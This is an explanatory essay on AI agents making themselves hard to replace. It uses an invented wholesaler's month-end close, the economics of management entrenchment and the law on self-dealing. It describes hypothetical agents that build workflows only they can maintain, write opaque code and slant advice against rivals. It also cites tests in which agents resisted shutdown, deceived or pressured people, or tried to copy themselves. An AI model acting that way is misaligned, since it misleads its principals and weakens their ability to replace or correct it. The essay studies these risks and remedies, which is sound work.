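# AI agents steering work toward their own continued use

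## What the behaviour is and where it could come from

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and making choices without asking a person to approve each one. Firms now give agents long-lasting work, such as software that stays in use for years or a monthly report. An agent doing this work can make itself hard to do without by building processes only it can maintain, writing code people cannot follow, advising the firm to hand more work to AI, or talking down the alternatives. Economists who study company managers call making oneself costly to replace "entrenchment", and they have a formal model of it. There are also legal rules against self-dealing, the use of a position of trust for one's own benefit. Both the model and the rules were developed for people, and it is unclear how much of either applies to AI agents.

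### A month-end close

Suppose the financial controller of a wholesale business asks an AI agent to automate the monthly close, in which staff match invoices to payments, correct the ledger and produce the report that managers and lenders read. The agent chooses the design and writes the code. After the first close goes well, the controller asks what the firm should automate next. Some months later, when the subscription to the agent is up for renewal, she asks whether a rival product would do the job better.

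The wholesaler is invented, but real agents are designed for this kind of work. *Agents for financial services*, a product announcement from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists ten ready-made agent templates. One of them, the "month-end closer", works through the close checklist, prepares journal entries and produces the reports. Customers can run it beside an analyst or let it work autonomously on a schedule, though Anthropic says that people still approve the results before anyone files or acts on them. This is a vendor's description of its own product, but accountants describe similar uses. *Four AI agent use cases for finance teams*, from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, includes agents that check the ledger throughout the month and alert staff to problems such as a subscription invoice that was due by the 28th but has not arrived.

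All four behaviours could arise in the wholesaler example, starting with how the agent designs the monthly close. It could build a scheduled program with a written checklist, which any competent bookkeeper or programmer could take over. Or it could design a workflow that only it can maintain, in which it reads the unmatched items each month, decides how to treat them, and keeps its exceptions for each supplier in notes laid out for its own later use. The close would then stop if the wholesaler switched the agent off. This may still be the right design, because some of those items require judgement and no fixed rule would settle them.

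An agent can write code that people cannot follow even when the design is sound. The matching program might produce correct figures but run to thousands of lines, with no tests, meaningless variable names and the same tax rule written out in six places. When the tax rate changes, the firm's only programmer looks at the code, gives up and asks the agent to make the change.

The agent also recommends that AI take over credit control and supplier payments too, but doesn't mention that the accounting package the firm already owns can send payment reminders. It gives the controller a page about the risks of migrating to the rival product, every sentence of which could be true, and one line about the rival's merits.

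In this story, the firm is the principal, the person or organisation that a human or AI agent acts for. The agent is the incumbent, whoever does the work now and could lose it. A replacement is whoever or whatever would take over the work, such as the rival product, a newer model from the same maker, a plain script, or the bookkeeper who used to do the close.

The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* defines an AI agent as a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them somewhat independently, using tools where needed, in pursuit of particular goals. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats agency as a matter of degree and looks at how much a system does between one point of human involvement and the next. Those intervals give an agent room to entrench itself. If it had to clear every design choice with the controller,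 it could still steer her, but it would have to do so in plain view.

AI developers also use "principal" in a wider sense. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values and behaviour the company intends for its models, names three kinds of principal: Anthropic itself, the "operators" who build products on its models, and the end users. In this sense, the agent acts for both its seller and its buyer, whose interests conflict when the controller asks about a rival. The plain sense is more useful in the wholesaler's case, where the firm is the principal because it gave the agent the work and the agent does it on the firm's behalf.

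### Why an agent's choices outlast the task

A chatbot's answer usually goes no further than the person reading it, who can use it, check it or ignore it. Its advice may have lasting effects, as when someone signs a ten-year lease because of it, but a person still takes the action. Wang and colleagues point out that earlier research on people and AI could treat the single output as its unit of analysis because acting on the world was left to the user.

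Agents make and act on many decisions themselves. Prakash (2026), in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, contrasts a single turn, in which an agent takes an input, decides, acts and replies, with work that strings many turns together over days or weeks. His example is an agent that keeps a manufacturer's parts in stock. It gathers quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order, and waits three weeks for the goods. By the time the manager approves the price, the agent has already chosen the supplier.

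Information also has to carry over from one piece of work to the next. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that spend most of their time asleep. An event wakes the agent, which works for a while, writes what happened to a stored record, and goes back to sleep, repeating this cycle indefinitely. For the wholesaler, that record would hold exceptions, such as one supplier billing in euros and another always billing late. By the twelfth close, the record has become part of how the firm keeps its books, and somebody else must be able to read it if the firm stops using the agent.

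Agents can produce a large volume of work. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, ran hundreds of agents at once on one project, and they wrote over a million lines of code. This is the company's own account, and a line count doesn't measure quality, but few firms could spare anyone to read that much code.

*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) measured how long such work stays in place by following 648,959 lines of code that agents and people had added to 215 open-source projects. The lines came from 2,794 merged pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project has accepted, and each line was tracked for at least five months. Counting every pull request equally, later edits changed or deleted 34.5% of the human lines, 24.1% of the lines from assistants that work under a developer's supervision (mainly GitHub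 Copilot and OpenAI Codex), and 38.0% of the lines from Devin, which its maker offers as an autonomous software engineer. Most of what the agents wrote was therefore still unchanged months after the task was over.

Whether agent code lasts longer than human code is much less certain. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) varied nine measurement choices over 88 analyses and found that the answer for Devin depended on those choices. However the changes were counted, people made most of the later changes to agent code. When an agent did make the change, it was almost always the agent that had written the code. These are open-source projects where people can review a contribution before accepting it, so the wholesaler with its one programmer may fare worse. Still, the finding is somewhat reassuring, because agent code can stay in a project without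 depending on the agent for changes. Survival figures don't show whether a line lasted because it works or because people were afraid to change it.

### Three possible sources

Suppose the wholesaler's agent does keep its exceptions in notes that nobody else can use. Why would it?

The agent might have a goal that its continued use serves, which need not be anything like a wish to live. An agent pursuing almost any long-term goal does better if it stays in operation, and Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom predicted for this kind of reason that AI systems would tend to resist shutdown. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) draws together tests by Anthropic, Palisade Research and Apollo Research that put agents under difficult conditions. Some agents resisted being switched off, some deceived or pressured people to keep running, and a few tried to copy themselves to a different computer.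 The paper cautions that these results don't mean current systems want to survive. The results are also only loosely relevant to the month-end close, where the agent is choosing a file format and nothing threatens it.

Training might equally have left a habit that serves no aim. Rahman and colleagues observe that developers evaluate coding tools almost only when the code is produced, by measures such as whether it passes its tests. If training rewards follow the same measures, an agent loses no reward for code that the next person cannot read, and it would write tangled programs even with no stake in its own future. Habits can also spread from one setting to another. Anthropic writes in its constitution that, on its present understanding, training Claude in even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects on the model's picture of itself. Its example is a model that learns always to recommend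 professional help and generalises to protecting itself ahead of the person it is talking to. If Anthropic is right, a model that learned to praise its maker's products in one setting could carry that slant into its advice to the controller without anyone having intended it.

The third candidate is the commercial interest of the company that built or deployed the agent, which earns money as long as the wholesaler keeps paying. Anthropic acknowledges this kind of interest in its constitution, which calls Claude "central to Anthropic's commercial success". That sentence is not an instruction to any model to make itself hard to replace, and every vendor could write one like it. But the interest could still affect the wholesaler's books in several ways. The company deploying the agent could instruct it to favour the company's own products. A product team could store the notes in a format that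 only its own software opens, without the model doing anything. Or a developer could train the system on a measure such as renewals.

That last route overlaps with the previous source. *ComBodied Agents* (2026), a paper on persistent, personalised assistants, warns that a system optimised for engagement, retention or upselling "may learn to increase dependence". This is a warning rather than a finding, and the paper focuses more on users' wellbeing than on bookkeeping, but the mechanism is plausible. The company picks the target and training produces behaviour that meets it, without anyone deciding that customers should be unable to leave.

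The controller cannot use the file, and its contents would be the same whichever of these histories produced it. Anthropic advertises a full audit log for agents that run on its platform, in which a customer's staff can inspect every tool call and decision. Such a log could show when the agent wrote the file and what it had read beforehand, but it would be weaker evidence of why the agent wrote it. The controller could ask the agent, but the reply would come from the system she is asking about. It is also possible that the notes are simply the best way to do the job, and that the agent would have written them even if the firm had planned to retire it the next morning.

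The remedy depends on the source of the behaviour. A developer can retrain a habit, and a customer can negotiate over a file format, but an aim of the agent's own would be more serious for everyone. Outsiders see only the behaviour, though, and someone has to notice it before the question of its source or remedy comes up.

### What a definition has to do

The same puzzle arises with people. *Agents and the Hidden Cost of Making Things Easier* (2026) describes a Formula One team whose entire race strategy ran in one Excel spreadsheet that only the engineer who built it understood. The author, who was consulting for the team, attributes this to mastery rather than incompetence, but also calls the spreadsheet "a claim on power". The team would have ended up with the same file whether the engineer wanted to be irreplaceable or just loved Excel.

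A definition based on motive (the agent did this *in order to* stay in use) matches what most people find objectionable, but an outsider has no good way to apply it. One based on effect (the agent's work made it harder to replace) is more promising for an auditor, but it covers far too much, because anyone who does a job well for a year learns things that a newcomer doesn't know.

Outsiders can classify what agents do without guessing at motives, at least for some kinds of failure. Wang and colleagues sorted 695 documented incidents into 12 failure modes, each tied to observable evidence in the reports. Two of them independently coded 139 of the incidents and agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.74 and 0.93 depending on the mode (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). However, none of the 12 modes describes an agent making itself hard to replace. The closest is unhealthy dependency,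 which is defined by what happens to the user rather than by what the agent did to cause it. It accounts for 54 incidents, only five of them at high autonomy.

That gap is poor evidence that entrenchment is rare. Incident repositories collect failures that somebody noticed and reported, and a wholesaler that renews every year because leaving is too much trouble has no incident to report. A harder problem is that entrenchment is less obvious than a failure such as a deleted database. To show that an agent entrenched itself, one has to compare the system it built with a plainer one it could have built, and show that the plainer one would have served the firm just as well.

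It remains to be asked whether any of the four behaviours can be defined precisely enough for an agent to follow a rule against it, and for an outsider with the finished system and the logs to tell whether the agent did. As Anthropic's constitution points out, clear rules make violations easier to identify but lead to poor outcomes when followed rigidly in unforeseen cases. At the wholesaler, a loose rule would allow the unusable notes, while a strict one would stop the agent from using its judgement on invoices that do not match, which is much of what the controller wanted it for.

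## How managers make themselves costly to replace

Economists studied a version of the wholesaler's problem long before AI agents existed. *Management Entrenchment* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1989) describes a secretary who has an incentive to keep records or computer files in a form that is very hard for anyone else to figure out. By doing so, she uses her employer's resources to make herself irreplaceable. A plant manager can do the same by hiding details of the operation from headquarters, or by always being halfway through a project that only he can finish.

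They focus mainly on the chief executive but say the model applies to anyone who values their job. Fulghieri and Hodrick (2006) likewise count entrenchment among "influence costs", the inefficiencies that arise when managers lower in a hierarchy act to protect themselves.

Shleifer and Vishny's model is useful for defining entrenchment because it doesn't depend on whether managers ultimately want money, fame or perks. A manager can get any of these more easily from owners who would struggle to replace him, so he has reason to spend the firm's money on assets that are worth more under him than under the best alternative manager. Shleifer and Vishny call this manager-specific investment. The equivalent for an AI agent is agent-specific work, whose results are worth more, or cost less to maintain, under the agent that did it than under the best replacement.

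Shleifer and Vishny give the example of a railway with plenty of spare cash. Its chief executive, who is the best person available to run it, can upgrade the railway or pay the cash out as dividends. They argue that he will upgrade even when dividends would be better for shareholders, because shareholders would lose more by putting a worse manager in charge of a bigger railway. The prediction doesn't depend on whether he enjoys running railways.

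### The model

Let a be the incumbent's ability to manage a particular investment, r the ability of the best replacement, I the amount invested and p the cost per unit. B(I) is the profit that the investment brings per unit of ability, before subtracting its cost. It rises with I, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. Before the manager takes any pay, the firm under the incumbent is worth

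V = a·B(I) − p·I

A replacement inherits the investment and can add a further amount J, so under the replacement the firm is worth

r·B(I + J) − p·(I + J)

Shleifer and Vishny make two key assumptions. The first is that the investment is irreversible, so J cannot be negative, and a replacement who would have preferred a smaller plant cannot sell part of it and recover the money. This is why hiring people is a poor way for a manager to entrench himself, since a successor can fire them. A specialised plant that would sell only at a large loss works much better. The second assumption is that the incumbent is better than the replacement at managing this investment, so a is greater than r. An incumbent who is worse at the firm's present business has a reason to move the firm into one that suits him.

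The order of events also matters. The manager invests first, and the board lets him, either because it knows too little to judge the project or because it approves of his general strategy. Only afterwards do they negotiate his pay. By then the money is gone whoever runs the firm, so its cost drops out of the comparison. The replacement would not want to add to an investment that is already too large for him, so J is zero, and the difference in profits between the two managers is

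gap = (a − r)·B(I)

The manager's pay is a function f of this gap, and it rises by less than the gap does. Pay here includes the company aircraft, donations to his favourite charities, and pet projects that the board accepts while knowing they are wasteful. The function also allows for leniency by the board, which fires the manager only if it expects the firm to earn more than some amount C extra under a replacement. A vigilant board has a C close to zero, but Shleifer and Vishny think many boards are passive and C is often very high.

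The investment that maximises the firm's value before pay satisfies

a·B′(I) = p

where B′(I) is the extra profit per unit of ability from the last unit invested. The manager's own best choice is different. If he owns a share s of the firm, he receives his pay plus that share of whatever remains, and he invests until

s·[a·B′(I) − p] + (1 − s)·f′·(a − r)·B′(I) = 0

Here f′ is the fraction of each increase in the gap that goes into his pay. At the level of investment that is best for the firm, the term in square brackets is zero, so investing slightly more costs the firm almost nothing. The other term is still positive because more investment widens the gap. He therefore keeps investing until the loss on his shares cancels the gain in his pay.

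Earlier theory had predicted too little investment of this kind. Oliver Williamson, and later Klein, Crawford and Alchian, studied assets that are valuable only within one relationship, such as tooling that a parts maker builds for a single carmaker. Once the tooling exists, the carmaker can demand a lower price, so a parts maker who foresees this builds less of it. The parts maker is risking its own money, whereas managers invest the shareholders' money and become more costly to replace with each investment, so they invest too much.

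### An example with numbers

The following numbers are invented. Let B(I) = 2√I, and let each unit of investment cost 1. The incumbent's ability is 1.2, and the replacement's is 1.0. The manager owns 20% of the firm, and his pay is half the gap.

With this B, the last unit invested brings in 1/√I per unit of ability. The firm does best when 1.2/√I = 1, so I = 1.44. The manager does best when 0.2 × (1.2/√I − 1) + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2/√I = 0, so √I = 1.6 and I = 2.56.

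| | Best investment for the firm | Manager's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Amount invested | 1.44 | 2.56 |
| Firm value before pay, under the incumbent | 1.44 | 1.28 |
| Firm value before pay, under the replacement | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| Gap | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Manager's pay | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Firm value after pay | 1.20 | 0.96 |
| Manager's pay plus his 20% share | 0.48 | 0.512 |
| Other owners' 80% share | 0.96 | 0.768 |

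The manager gains 0.032 by overinvesting, and the other owners lose 0.192, six times as much. Shleifer and Vishny make the general point that although management pay may be small relative to the value of the firm, pursuing it can cause enormous distortion.

Once the incumbent has invested 2.56, the firm is worth 0.96 with him and 0.64 without him, so the owners would lose by firing him. They would still have done better to hire the less able manager at the start. If that manager had invested his own best amount of 1 and taken no premium, the firm would have been worth 1.00.

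The result depends heavily on the manager's ownership share. If he owns 10% of the firm instead of 20%, he invests 4.41 and the firm's value before pay drops to 0.63. At 5%, he invests 9.61 and the value is negative. Shleifer and Vishny acknowledge that only his ownership limits him in their equations, and they expect that in practice the board or a hostile bidder would step in once profits fell too low.

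### What owners lose

The example combines two costs that the paper treats separately. The first is waste, which makes the manager and the owners poorer as a group. The firm invests too much or in the wrong things, and its value before pay falls from 1.44 to 1.28. The second is a transfer, which only moves money from the owners to the manager by giving the manager a larger share of the firm's value.

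Owners can lose money to the manager even when nothing is wasted. At the best investment of 1.44, the manager takes 0.24 and the firm is left with 1.20. The owners would be better off with a plainer project worth 1.25 that any competent manager could run. Shleifer and Vishny point out that a board may therefore block an investment that would raise the firm's value, because the manager cannot credibly promise not to exploit his position later. Similarly, a plain script could be the better purchase for the wholesaler even if the agent's own workflow produced a slightly better close.

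The transfer does not always involve waste. *The dark side of internal capital markets* models division managers who take time away from productive work to improve their bargaining position, and notes that this need not distort investment by itself, even if the chief executive has to overpay them. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, the manager improves his position through the investment itself, so the distortion is harder to avoid.

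A manager can also entrench himself through the firm's contracts. Some contracts do this explicitly, such as a loan that falls due if the management changes. The board can see such a contract and limit it, so Shleifer and Vishny treat the benefit to the manager as part of his pay. Implicit contracts are harder to control. If a manager makes an unwritten promise to promote a valuable employee, the employee is relying on the manager's reputation, and the promise may be worthless once he leaves. A written contract would still bind the firm, so managers have a reason to leave agreements unwritten even when writing them down would cost nothing.

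The paper's example is Steve Ross, then head of Warner and one of the highest-paid chief executives in the United States. His friend Steven Spielberg had threatened to stop making films with the studio if Ross left. Shleifer and Vishny use this kind of loyalty to explain why a company's share price can jump when an executive dies suddenly, even though firing him would have been a mistake. A fired executive can take his relationships with him, but when an executive dies, the firm probably inherits many of them and no longer pays his wage.

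### Remedies

Since boards find it hard to judge individual projects, Shleifer and Vishny expect firms to rely on simple rules. One such rule is capital rationing, in which a head office gives each division a fixed amount to invest, or accepts only projects whose expected return is well above the firm's cost of capital. Rationing stops some good projects, but it also stops some entrenching investments and slows down the others, so that the head office can see how a manager performs before giving him more.

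They argue that these practices are hard to explain unless something distorts the proposals divisions submit. That is weak evidence for entrenchment in particular, because high required returns have other explanations. Rasmusen (1992) quotes Hayes and Garvin's complaint in the *Harvard Business Review* that companies were demanding pre-tax returns of 30% or more that had little to do with their real cost of capital. Hayes and Garvin blamed excessive caution among managers.

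Another remedy is to choose a manager whose own interests lead to good investments. The railway's board could have avoided its problem by appointing someone committed to shareholders' wealth instead of to railways. A board can also offer job security or generous severance pay, an idea that Shleifer and Vishny credit to Harry and Linda DeAngelo. A manager who will be well looked after when he leaves has less to gain from making himself costly to replace.

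All three remedies have the advantage of not requiring proof that a particular investment was entrenching. Each changes how much a manager can invest, who the manager is, or what the manager stands to lose.

### Projects that rivals cannot assess

In *Discouraging Rivals* (1992, published in the *American Economic Review* in 1995), Stiglitz and Edlin argue that managers who seek higher pay distort the form of a firm's investments as well as the amount. Any manager's contract can be renegotiated, and his pay is set by bargaining between the management, the board and rivals who want to run the firm. He therefore gains from anything that makes the rivals less eager to take over.

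In his Nobel lecture, Stiglitz says that managers take actions that increase information asymmetries (differences in what each side knows), which reduces competition for their jobs. He uses a hiring example to explain why ignorance would deter a rival. A worker's current employer knows how good she is and will match any outside offer below what she is worth, so an outsider can hire her only by overpaying. Outsiders who realise this bid cautiously. Someone bidding to take over a firm full of projects that only the current manager understands has a similar reason to be careful.

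Shleifer and Vishny describe an incumbent who really is better at running the asset, but a manager who relies on obscurity might be no better than his rivals, as long as they cannot tell. Obscurity also weakens the threat of a takeover, which was never a strong check on managers. Stiglitz (2004), in *Information and the Change in the Paradigm in Economics, Part 2*, recalls Grossman and Hart's argument that a small shareholder who expects a takeover to raise the share price will want to keep his shares, so the bids most worth making may fail even when everybody understands the firm.

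*Advising and Monitoring CEOs* (Baldenius, Melumad and Meng, 2010) models how shareholders could respond. In the model, the chief executive wants to invest more than is good for shareholders and has private information about the right amount. A project is more "complex" if it gives him a larger information advantage. Some directors are monitors, who try to find out what he knows, and others are advisers, who look for information he lacks. He cannot distort the decision if the monitors succeed, but he invests too much if they fail and the board has left the decision to him.

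Baldenius and colleagues find that when a chief executive can protect himself by choosing a complex project, shareholders can sometimes do better by committing beforehand to a board made up mostly of advisers than by adding monitors. The advisers' information is most valuable when the board makes the investment decision itself, so such a board is more likely to keep the decision. A chief executive who expects this has less to gain from complexity. The result is purely theoretical and depends on shareholders being able to fix the board's membership in advance.

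### The evidence on managers

The best-known numbers come from *Management Ownership and Market Valuation* (1988), published a year before the model. Morck, Shleifer and Vishny compared 371 of the Fortune 500 companies in 1980. They measured each firm's performance by Tobin's Q, its market value divided by the cost of replacing its physical assets. The average was 0.85. They estimated how Q varied with the percentage of the firm that its directors owned, allowing the slope to change at 5% and at 25%, and controlling for research spending, advertising, debt, size and industry.

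Q rose by 0.062 for each percentage point of board ownership up to 5%, fell by 0.016 per point between 5% and 25%, and rose by 0.008 per point above 25%. A firm whose directors owned 5% had a Q more than 0.3 higher than one whose directors owned almost nothing, but this advantage had disappeared by 25%.

The initial rise fits the idea that managers who own more of the firm bear more of the cost of their bad decisions. Morck and colleagues suggest that entrenchment explains the fall. Directors with larger holdings have more votes and are more likely to be founders or to have long tenure. Beyond 25%, they may already be so secure that owning more makes little difference to their position. Among older firms, Q was lower when a member of the founding family was in charge, which suggests that votes are not the only source of entrenchment.

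Morck and colleagues acknowledge that they had little theoretical reason to put the bends at 5% and 25%, and focused on them mostly because they fitted best among the pairs they tried. They also acknowledge that the simple averages show no clear pattern, partly because few firms had high board ownership, and that Dow Jones alone accounts for the high average among firms whose boards owned 60% to 65%.

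The pattern held up in several checks by Morck and colleagues, including leaving out the 46 firms with negligible board ownership and using values of Q from the years before and after. It was much weaker when they replaced Q with the profit rate. Only the rise in profit rate as board ownership increased to 5% remained statistically significant, and it amounted to 1.6 percentage points, compared with an average profit rate of 5.5%. Demsetz and Lehn had earlier found no relationship between profit rates and the holdings of large shareholders. Morck and colleagues attribute this to Demsetz and Lehn's use of a single straight line, which would miss a rise followed by a fall.

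A comparison of firms in one year cannot establish that ownership caused the differences in value. Managers may find it easier to afford a large stake in a firm that the market values poorly, which would produce some of the fall without any entrenchment. Morck and colleagues looked for signs of this and found that, above 5%, board ownership had almost no correlation with the size of the firm's assets. That makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The study also doesn't measure manager-specific investment. Morck and colleagues infer entrenchment from a fall in value, so their results support the model only indirectly.

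Evidence on acquisitions bears more directly on the mechanism, because buying a company is a large and visible investment. Shleifer and Vishny predict that managers will overpay for businesses that suit their own skills, especially when their present business is doing badly. They cite studies in which the buyer's share price often falls when it announces a bid, and one by Lang, Stulz and Walkling in which bidders with a low Tobin's Q (market value relative to the replacement cost of assets) lost value. They also cite evidence that managers who owned little of their company's stock made acquisitions that reduced shareholders' wealth. These results fit the model, but managers' overconfidence or liking for running large companies could also explain them.

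In a later study, *Antitakeover provisions and investment in mergers and acquisitions*, Carline and Gogineni (2021) examined company rules that make a hostile takeover harder. If job security allowed managers to waste money, firms with more of these protections should make more bad acquisitions. Because firms may adopt such rules in response to their circumstances, Carline and Gogineni used instrumental variables, a method that tries to isolate differences in protection unrelated to those circumstances. Better-protected firms instead made fewer acquisitions, and the ones they made were more likely to benefit shareholders and to be personally risky for the managers.

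Carline and Gogineni's finding is a problem for anyone who equates protection with entrenchment, but less of a problem for Shleifer and Vishny. They deliberately left takeover defences out of their model because, they reasoned, boards understand and approve them. They had also suggested that a secure manager has less reason to make entrenching investments, which is at least compatible with the finding.

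Shleifer and Vishny accept that most investments that build on a manager's strengths are probably good for the firm, even though they also make him harder to replace. They concede that it would be extremely difficult to reject the view that managers choose projects simply because they like them, since a taste for the project could explain any choice. Stiglitz describes a related difficulty. To show that a firm is not maximising its value, one has to know what else it could have done and what would have happened. A few cases are clear, such as investment funds that trade for less than their holdings are worth and could raise their value by dissolving, but an unnecessary railway upgrade is much harder to identify.

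### How well the model fits an AI agent

The wholesaler's agent resembles a manager in that it invests someone else's resources. The firm pays for the subscription, supplies the data and adapts its routines to whatever the agent builds. If the agent gains anything from being hard to replace, the model predicts that the agent will do too much agent-specific work, as it predicts for managers.

It is less clear whether an agent gains anything, because it has no wage. If pay doesn't depend on the gap, f′ is zero and even a self-interested manager with some shares chooses the investment that is best for the firm. Some other reward therefore has to take the place of pay, and it may differ across the three possible sources of the behaviour. For an agent with a goal that its continued use serves, the reward would be staying in use and having more freedom to act, which Shleifer and Vishny already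 include among the things managers want. For an agent whose developer trained it on customer renewals, it would be its training score. For the vendor, it is revenue. The model fits the vendor best, because a customer who cannot easily leave is more likely to accept a price rise.

The model doesn't apply if the agent is only repeating a habit from training, because then there is no equivalent of the manager's pay. An agent that writes tangled code out of habit should write it just as often in a script that the firm will run once and throw away. If tangled code appeared mainly in long-lasting systems where the agent could be replaced, that would be more consistent with entrenchment, although long-lasting systems are also more complicated to begin with.

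The agent has no ownership share either. In the model, shares matter only because they make the manager care about the firm's value. A manager with no shares whose pay rises with the gap has no reason ever to stop investing. Training could give an agent a similar concern for its principal, and an agent that gave the firm's value full weight would choose the best investment. But the wholesaler would have to infer that weight from the agent's behavior, whereas Morck and colleagues could get directors' holdings from a published list.

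Board leniency corresponds to how far the agent can fall below the best alternative before the firm replaces it. A controller who considers rivals only when the subscription is up for renewal is fairly lenient, and one who never tries a rival is very lenient. Leniency is separate from the gap, which depends on what the agent has built. Shleifer and Vishny mention that managers can influence their board's leniency, for example by helping to choose outside directors. The wholesaler's agent has a similar opportunity when the controller asks it to assess the rival product.

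The comparison with managers is weakest when the replacement is another AI system. A vendor can start a second copy of the same model and give it the same files, which no company can do with a chief executive. The copy is as able as the original, so a equals r and the gap is zero however much the original has built. An agent therefore cannot entrench itself against its own copies in this way, but the model or its vendor may still have an advantage over competitors. Whether this kind of entrenchment is possible depends on whether the incumbent is taken to be the agent, the model or the vendor.

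A successor may also be able to read what the agent left behind. The secretary takes some of her knowledge with her when she leaves, but much of what the agent has learned about the wholesaler's suppliers is in its stored notes, and a rival model might understand notes that a bookkeeper could not. It could also rewrite a tangled program for far less than a human programmer would charge. Agent-specific work would then be much easier to reverse than investment in a specialised plant. This depends on the firm being able to export the notes and on the rival understanding them, which the firm would have to test. The gap between the agent and its replacement could be small if the replacement is another AI agent and large if it is a person.

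Some of these remedies apply to agents more easily than others. Capital rationing has a direct equivalent. The wholesaler lets the agent automate one part of the close, then checks that someone else can run it before handing over the next. Selection is harder when the buyer cannot see the agent's priorities. Severance pay does not apply to an agent without a wage, but the wholesaler could agree to pay the vendor for a clean handover, which would reduce what the vendor loses when the wholesaler leaves.

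Shleifer and Vishny also observe that a board may easily see that an investment has made the firm more dependent on its manager but be unsure whether the investment was a good one. Similarly, the controller can find out how dependent the firm has become on the agent by having someone else run the close for a month, but that would not tell her whether the agent built more than the job required.

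## Self-dealing in law and in the rules written for AI agents

Judges face the same difficulty as the controller. A court hears a complaint about a trustee or company director after the fact, knows less than the person it is judging, and has to guess what would have happened otherwise. Three centuries ago, an English judge dealt with this by ruling without asking whether the deal had done any harm.

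His decision is a foundation of the modern duty of loyalty, the duty to act in the principal's interest rather than one's own. It binds trustees, directors, lawyers and others who act for someone else, and self-dealing is the typical breach. Trust law and company law enforce the duty differently, and rules for AI agents could borrow from either.

### The lease on Romford market

In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held a lease of the profits of Romford market on behalf of a child. When the lease was about to run out, he asked the landlord to renew it for the child. The landlord refused because a child could not be bound by the promises in a lease. The trustee then took a new lease in his own name.

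The child had apparently lost nothing, since the landlord would not have dealt with him anyway. Lord Chancellor King still ordered the trustee to hand over the lease and the profits. He conceded it might seem hard that the trustee was "the only person of all mankind who might not have the lease". But he thought few leases would be renewed for beneficiaries if trustees could keep the ones that landlords had refused to renew. A trustee who gains from a refusal has little reason to argue with the landlord, and nobody can find out afterwards how hard he tried.

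If a trustee buys property from the trust or sells property to it, the beneficiary can have the sale set aside even if the price was fair. American lawyers call this the "no further inquiry" rule. To avoid this risk, the trustee needs authority from the terms of the trust, fully informed beneficiaries, or a court.

John Langbein's *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty* (2005) argues against the rule, saying it dates from a time when courts had poor means of establishing facts and trustees could easily hide what they had done. Modern trustees are often banks that keep detailed records and report to beneficiaries, and a beneficiary who sues can force them to produce documents. Langbein concluded that the strict rule prevents little wrongdoing that courts could not detect without it, and that it blocks transactions that would benefit the beneficiary. He noted that the law had already made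 many exceptions, such as letting a bank deposit trust money with itself. He proposed letting trustees defend a conflicted transaction by proving that it was prudent and in the beneficiaries' best interest.

Melanie Leslie replied in *In Defense of the No Further Inquiry Rule* (2005) that shareholders who distrust a director can sell their shares, but beneficiaries usually cannot sell their interests and may find it hard to remove the trustee. They also depend on the trustee for most of what they know about the trust. Litigating fairness is expensive, and a trustee who thinks he could prove a deal fair will be more tempted to risk self-dealing. In her view, the strict rule also does less harm than Langbein supposed, because a trustee with a good deal can ask for permission first.

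Much of this disagreement is about evidence, and AI agents don't fit neatly into either position. They can keep a far better record of their actions than any eighteenth-century trustee could, which supports Langbein's position. But a fairness defence would need to compare what the agent built with the plainer system it could have built instead, and the record doesn't include that system. At first, the wholesaler can leave more easily than a trust beneficiary can, but leaving gets harder each time the agent adds to the notes that only the agent can use.

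### Disclosure and approval

Company law is more permissive because directors often have good reasons to deal with their own companies. A founder may, for example, own the only suitable warehouse in town. In Delaware, whose law governs most large American companies, section 144 of the General Corporation Law protects such a deal if the director discloses his interest and the important facts, and if directors or shareholders with no stake in the deal approve it. Without independent approval, the deal can still stand if it is fair to the company, but the director generally has to prove that both the price and the process were fair.

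The strict trust rule is close to a bright-line rule, which forbids an act whatever its merits in the case at hand. Company law's route through disclosure and approval is a conditional permission, which allows an act only if a stated check has been passed. The wholesaler could write either for its agent:

- **Bright-line rule:** the agent must not give advice on whether to renew its own subscription.
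- **Conditional permission:** the agent may give that advice only after it has reminded the controller that it is one of the candidates, and after someone with no stake in the answer has obtained the rival's terms.

The agent can follow either rule without examining its own motives. An outsider with the logs can check for the forbidden advice, or for the reminder and the date on the rival's quote, without judging the quality of the advice. Head offices like simple rules such as capital rationing for much the same reason.

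Company law's fairness defence is less suitable for this purpose. A judge applies it after the event and after hearing both sides. An agent that applied it while working would be judging its own conduct, and an auditor who checked the result would have to redo the whole assessment.

Each rule has a drawback. The bright-line rule deprives the controller of advice from the system with the most information about the close. The conditional permission depends on how carefully the controller checks, and a busy controller may approve whatever arrives. Company law has the same weakness, since directors with no financial stake in a deal may still be friends of the director who has one.

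### Why the choice of projects escapes

Both versions of the duty depend on courts being able to recognise a conflicted act. A trustee who buys the trust's house is on both sides of the sale. The railway's chief executive is on only one side if he upgrades the line with track from a company in which he has no interest, and he gains only because the railway now needs someone like him.

American courts judge such decisions under the business judgment rule, which presumes that directors acted in good faith, on adequate information, and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. A shareholder who cannot rebut that presumption loses, even if the decision looks foolish. In *Shlensky v Wrigley* (1968), a shareholder sued the owners of the Chicago Cubs baseball team because its president, Philip Wrigley, refused to install lights for night games. The other 19 major league teams all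 played some games at night. The shareholder said that Wrigley believed baseball was a daytime sport. An Illinois court dismissed the case because the complaint did not show fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest.

Courts do recognise entrenchment in its more obvious forms. In *Unocal v Mesa Petroleum* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors who fight off a takeover must first show that they reasonably saw a threat to the company and that their response was proportionate to it. The court was concerned that directors might be protecting their own positions. Judges therefore scrutinise takeover defences most closely, which Shleifer and Vishny left out of their model because boards can already see and understand them.

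Judges have good reasons for this restraint. They know less about railways than the people who run them, and directors could do very little if judges treated every specialised project as self-dealing.

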